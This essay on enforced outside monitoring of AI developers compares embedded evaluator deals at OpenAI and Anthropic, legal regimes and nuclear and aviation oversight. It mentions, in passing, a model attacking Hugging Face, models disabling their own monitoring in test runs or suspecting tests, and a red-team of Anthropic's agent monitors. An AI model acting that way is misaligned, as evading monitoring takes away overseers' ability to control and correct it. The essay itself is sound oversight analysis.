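Two dozen sources are stronger evidence than one unhappy employee, but they may have heard the same claims from the same colleagues, and some of the people Mills spoke to worked outside the companies. Outsiders can't check what the sources said about the models' reasoning. The report is still useful because it puts a warning on record with a date. If one of these models causes serious harm, neither company will be able to say that nobody inside had worried about it. But the report is too vague to score as a prediction, because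 it gives no specific event, deadline or probability.

Anthropic's point about internal models matters because the Hugging Face attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Withholding a model protects customers, but fewer outsiders can then notice when it misbehaves. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Logs of ordinary internal work could be especially useful to staff, since a model may be less likely to suspect a test during a routine job.

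## What enforced monitoring adds and what it can damage

A log of model misbehaviour can support an employee's warning only if someone with power reads it. A developer that keeps its own logs decides who reads them. Enforced monitoring would take that decision away from the developer, but few current arrangements for AI do so.

### Which arrangements a company can refuse

A developer can refuse to admit embedded evaluators, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both invited them. Dario Amodei pledged in September 2026 that Anthropic would admit them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee-like access". On 5 October, both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express that cited people familiar with the talks over terms. Anthropic replied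 that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic gave METR fairly generous terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less generous terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

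OpenAI negotiated separately with each of its four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks from early December and says the access is not "employee-level". Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks its role looks much like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

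The White House accord of September 2026 commits OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to using independent outside auditors, but it is voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and publish.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance, starting in 2028 (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers can't refuse the audit, but they hire the auditor themselves.

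The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through experts it appoints, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The AI Act's provisions on these models focus on documents and technical access, and don't expressly give the Commission a right to interview staff. They also apply mainly to models put on the EU market, so they might not cover a model like the one in the Hugging Face attack, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

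| Arrangement | Access to staff | Access to unreleased models | Publication | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, except on certain subjects | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors have, but not model architecture | METR controls its findings; Anthropic may redact | None |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Pre-approved staff; others only after telling OpenAI | Selected models | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions | None |
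| Transluce at OpenAI | Pre-approved researchers | At least one | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may ask for redactions elsewhere | None |
| White House accord | Left to each company | Left to each company | Left to each company | None |
| European Commission | No express right to interviews | Doubtful if the company never markets the model | No general duty to publish | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

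Congress might add an American equivalent. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would make developers report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Lawmakers were still rewriting it in November. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems. The final text will determine how much access reviewers get to staff and unreleased models, what they may publish and what penalties developers face for obstructing them.

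A lawsuit is another way to get information that a company would prefer to keep private. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over emails and make managers testify under oath, but usually only long after the decision that someone warned about.

### What monitoring could do for a warning

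An inspector gives an evaluator whose manager has rejected her finding a second route to someone with power. In the first section's illustration, four steps that each worked 80% of the time produced a successful warning 41% of the time. If the evaluator can also tell an inspector, who independently gets the problem fixed half the time, the chance that a warning she has given succeeds by at least one route rises from 64% to 82%. The overall chance of a successful warning rises to about 52%. The second route doesn't help if she doesn't notice the problem or doesn't speak up.

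An inspector can also compare what managers tell the public with the company's own records, as METR did at Anthropic in the autumn. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic found it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group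 says*.

An employee who had complained that the public report sounded too confident would now have outside support. Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily, so the case shows the value of access, whether or not it is compelled. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A regulator could read the same evidence, keep it secret and still order a change, whereas METR can only tell readers that something important is missing.

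Monitoring might also make it less risky for staff to raise concerns. If an inspector privately interviews everyone on a team every quarter, a manager can't tell from an interview that somebody complained. Under Apollo's terms, by contrast, OpenAI would learn of an approach from an employee it hadn't approved.

Finally, a penalty gives managers a reason to act on warnings that they would otherwise find too expensive. In the earlier model of repeated promises, management honoured a warning if its one-time gain from ignoring it, g, was no larger than the value of the staff candour it would lose. If an inspector discovers an ignored warning with probability s and the penalty is F, the condition becomes

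g ≤ dv/(1 − d) + sF.

The impatient management in that example (d = 0.5, v = 1) would give up a gain of at most 1. With a penalty of 20 and a 30% chance of discovery, that limit rises to 7. Under the same law and penalty, a 5% chance of discovery raises it only to 2.

### What an inspector can't see alone

An inspector's chance of finding a problem depends heavily on whether staff tell her where to look. Suppose a developer has 10,000 records of test runs, 20 of which show a model disabling its own monitoring. If she reads 100 records at random, she has about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If an engineer directs her to 500 runs from a particular week, which contain 15 of the 20, and she reads 100 of those at random, her chance rises to about 97%.

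Staff also know which tests the company planned but never ran, and which results surprised the people who ran them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of OpenAI's four assessors could read the company's internal Slack, where employees talk to each other. Assessors who can read a safety policy but not the staff's arguments about it may never learn that anyone disagreed.

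A skilled outsider can still find some problems alone. Charnock and colleagues recount that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This approach works for questions an outsider can test directly, such as whether a monitor catches a certain trick, but much less well for finding out why managers left a known weakness in place.

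### Inspectors at nuclear plants

American nuclear power has had enforced monitoring and protected reporting for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each site. Its rules entitle them to the same immediate access as regular plant employees. The plant's staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless she asks them to, so managers have little chance to prepare. The operator doesn't choose the inspectors, and the NRC rotates them between sites to keep them from growing too close to the people they monitor.

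Nuclear plant employees can take concerns directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and both federal law and the agency's own rules forbid retaliation. In 1996 the NRC added a policy statement on the "safety-conscious work environment," where people feel free to raise concerns with managers or the regulator. It expects operators to review concerns promptly, prioritize them by their importance for safety, and tell the employee the outcome. The statement is not binding by itself. But that same year the NRC ordered the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where managers had mishandled employees' concerns, to let an independent party oversee how it dealt with them. No AI developer has faced a comparable order.

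These arrangements failed badly at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held in the high-pressure coolant.

In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reported that the resident inspectors knew about acid deposits on the lid and about air monitors clogged with the same material. The inspectors did not realise what these signs could mean, so they did not fully inform agency specialists who might have understood them. NRC staff told the auditors that even a fuller report would not have led to more inspection, because the plant had a good performance rating.

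The agency also let concerns about cost delay a safety inspection. After engineers found dangerous cracks at another plant in 2001, it asked operators of high-risk reactors to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then accepted a shutdown in mid-February. The agency's inspector general later found that it had made that decision largely to limit the financial effect on the company.

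The company accepted in 2006 that prosecutors could prove its employees at the plant had knowingly misled the NRC, and paid $28 million. One engineer said that he had pressed for a proper cleaning of the lid and that the company dismissed him for raising concerns. A jury later convicted him of taking part in the deception. If both his account and the verdict are right, he raised a concern with his managers and also helped hide it from the regulator.

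Davis-Besse therefore weakens the case for relying on access alone. The inspectors could walk through the plant whenever they liked, but they lacked the expertise to interpret what they saw, and the people with that expertise didn't tell them. The monitoring still helped, because workers found the hole while repairing cracks that the NRC had required them to look for. Before letting the plant restart two years later, the agency also examined whether the plant's employees were willing to raise concerns.

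An AI inspectorate would probably find it harder to build expertise than a nuclear inspectorate does. Reactor designs change slowly, so an inspector can spend several years learning one. An AI developer may train a new model in months, and many of the people who could judge it already work for a developer.

### Reports that limit punishment

Aviation has a system that gets information from people who have reason to hide it. In 1975 the FAA began inviting pilots and controllers to report hazards and mistakes. It soon had NASA collect the reports instead, because people were reluctant to report to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns, and can alert the FAA to an urgent hazard without saying who reported it.

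A pilot who files a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension for breaking a rule, but only if the breach was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first violation in five years. The FAA can still record the violation. Crews have filed well over a million reports, which describe many near misses that no inspector saw. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to calculate how common a mistake is.

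A similar system would suit some AI staff well. After the attack on Hugging Face, the on-call employees who had let OpenAI's test continue in June 2026 had reason not to explain their decision. If a confidential report limited their punishment, they might describe what the alert looked like and how many false alarms they had seen that week. Other developers could use that information.

NASA's system is less suited to the evaluator whose warning was rejected. She has made no mistake, so she doesn't need immunity from a regulator. She fears her employer and wants someone to overrule a decision, which NASA's system can't do. In aviation, the FAA enforces the rules and NASA collects the confidential reports. An AI regulator could also let a separate body collect confidential reports. But removing the name from a report would protect one pilot among thousands much better than one of four people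 who saw a test result.

### Whether control drives out goodwill

Some experiments suggest that controlling people makes them less willing to help. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld paired students as principal and agent. Each agent had 120 points and chose how many to give up. Every point cost the agent one and gave the principal two. Before the agent chose, the principal could either impose a minimum or leave the choice completely free. Different groups played with different minimums:

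| Minimum available to the principal | Average given when the principal imposed it | Average given when the principal left the agent free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 17.4 |

Requiring a low minimum contribution backfired. Agents who would have given 25 points without a minimum gave about half as many when the principal required at least 5, apparently because they took the requirement as a sign of distrust. A minimum of 20 increased contributions overall, because it raised those of selfish agents by more than it reduced those of generous ones. Agents also gave considerably more when the rules of the experiment imposed a minimum than when a principal chose the same one. A law that applies to every developer is more like a minimum imposed by the rules than one chosen by a principal.

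Bruno Frey argued in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?* (1993) that monitoring disciplines people but can also crowd out their own motivation, especially when they have a personal relationship with whoever monitors them. Harry Barkema tested this on 116 managers at Dutch companies in *Do Top Executives Work Harder When They Are Monitored?* (1995). Managers supervised more closely by their own chief executive worked fewer hours, while those supervised more closely by a distant parent company worked more. Hours are a crude measure of effort, and the study can't establish the direction of cause, because a chief executive may watch a lazy manager more closely.

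Later work suggests the effect is smaller. In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner ran four replications of Falk and Kosfeld's treatments with the two lower minimums, involving 476 participants. They still found that control discouraged some people, but usually not enough to cancel its benefits.

All these studies concern the goodwill of the person being controlled. In AI, an inspector would monitor management, while the person whose candour matters most is an employee. If the results carry over, managers would do less of what the law doesn't require. For example, they might stop inviting extra evaluators or publish only the minimum. This would be a loss at a company that already does more than a law would require, but little loss elsewhere. The table also suggests that a token audit could be worse than none, because it signals distrust and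 secures very little.

Monitoring could reduce staff's candour in ways that the experiments don't cover, even though staff might welcome a check on the managers they fear. Once an inspector can read every message, lawyers may tell researchers to raise doubts by phone. Managers who think that safety staff talk to the regulator may stop inviting them to the meetings where problems first come up. Mowshowitz quotes the argument that embedded evaluation works only if safety researchers have clear lines of trust with both the executives and the evaluators. The autumn dismissals at OpenAI damaged that trust, whatever the reason for them, because one of the three researchers heard that he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR.

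### The argument for enforcement, premise by premise

People who want enforced monitoring usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Safety staff depend on management for their pay, resources and careers.
2. That dependence makes their warnings unreliable, because some go unspoken and others lose force.
3. Internal channels and legal protections don't remove the dependence.
4. Therefore, the public needs outside enforcement.

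A critic could accept the first premise but argue that it doesn't have to stay true. Developers chose to let managers set safety teams' budgets, and they could give that job to a board committee instead. This argument is convincing for budgets and promotions but less so for shares, because even an evaluator whom nobody can dismiss loses money if she owns shares and her finding delays a stock-market listing.

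The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about weak monitoring even though they depended on the company, but the executives put speed first. The premise may still hold for others, since two emails don't show how many people kept quiet. But braver staff won't help much when managers hear a warning clearly and reject it. In that case, the argument supports having someone who can make the managers justify their decision.

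A critic of the third premise can say that protections only have to change enough decisions about whether to speak. In the earlier model, reducing the chance of retaliation from 10% to 8% was enough to make the researcher speak. The objection is fair as it applies to speaking, but most of the protections apply to the employee's job, and none of them requires a manager to delay a launch.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if an outside enforcer would do better than the people inside. The critics' best evidence concerns this fourth premise.

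Inspectors can come to share the interests of the companies they inspect. The NRC worried about what a shutdown would cost Davis-Besse's owner, and FAA managers overruled their own staff in agreements with Boeing. AI evaluators already face such pressures. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to use organisations that have no other significant business with them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, has run a joint business group with the company since December 2025, and Anthropic pays for its work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. If a public body paid evaluators from a levy on all developers, an evaluator could deliver bad news without losing a client, though she might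 still hope for a job at the developer later.

Secrets are a more awkward problem, because precautions against leaks can discourage staff from talking. Companies and evaluators have discussed having a company employee watch embedded teams at work, according to The Indian Express. Charnock and colleagues also list supervision among the possible safeguards. Few people will tell an assessor that their manager hid a result while a colleague of that manager is in the room. Other precautions are less likely to discourage staff from speaking openly. The evaluator can leave all documents on site and agree not to work for a rival for a period after the assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes such cooling-off periods. The company could also exempt private interviews from supervision and accept some extra risk of leaks.

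Audits can turn into box-ticking, particularly when they check compliance with a policy that the developer wrote. A company that expects an audit has a reason to promise less, and an auditor can then certify that it kept every promise. Similarly, Davis-Besse's good rating gave the agency a reason not to look further. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a way to take unresolved problems to the board. They propose later adding a government body for serious cases in which everything else has failed.

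Finally, some companies have stopped work without being ordered to. OpenAI put a major training run on hold in August and then dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed part of a model's training to improve security. These decisions cost money, and they contradict the view that developers never put safety first. It is less clear how voluntary they were. thezvi welcomed OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors partly because nobody had forced the company to sign them, while ITPro thought political pressure had forced the company to act. If ITPro is right, the prospect of enforcement was already part of the reason OpenAI acted, and the company could become less cooperative once that prospect fades.
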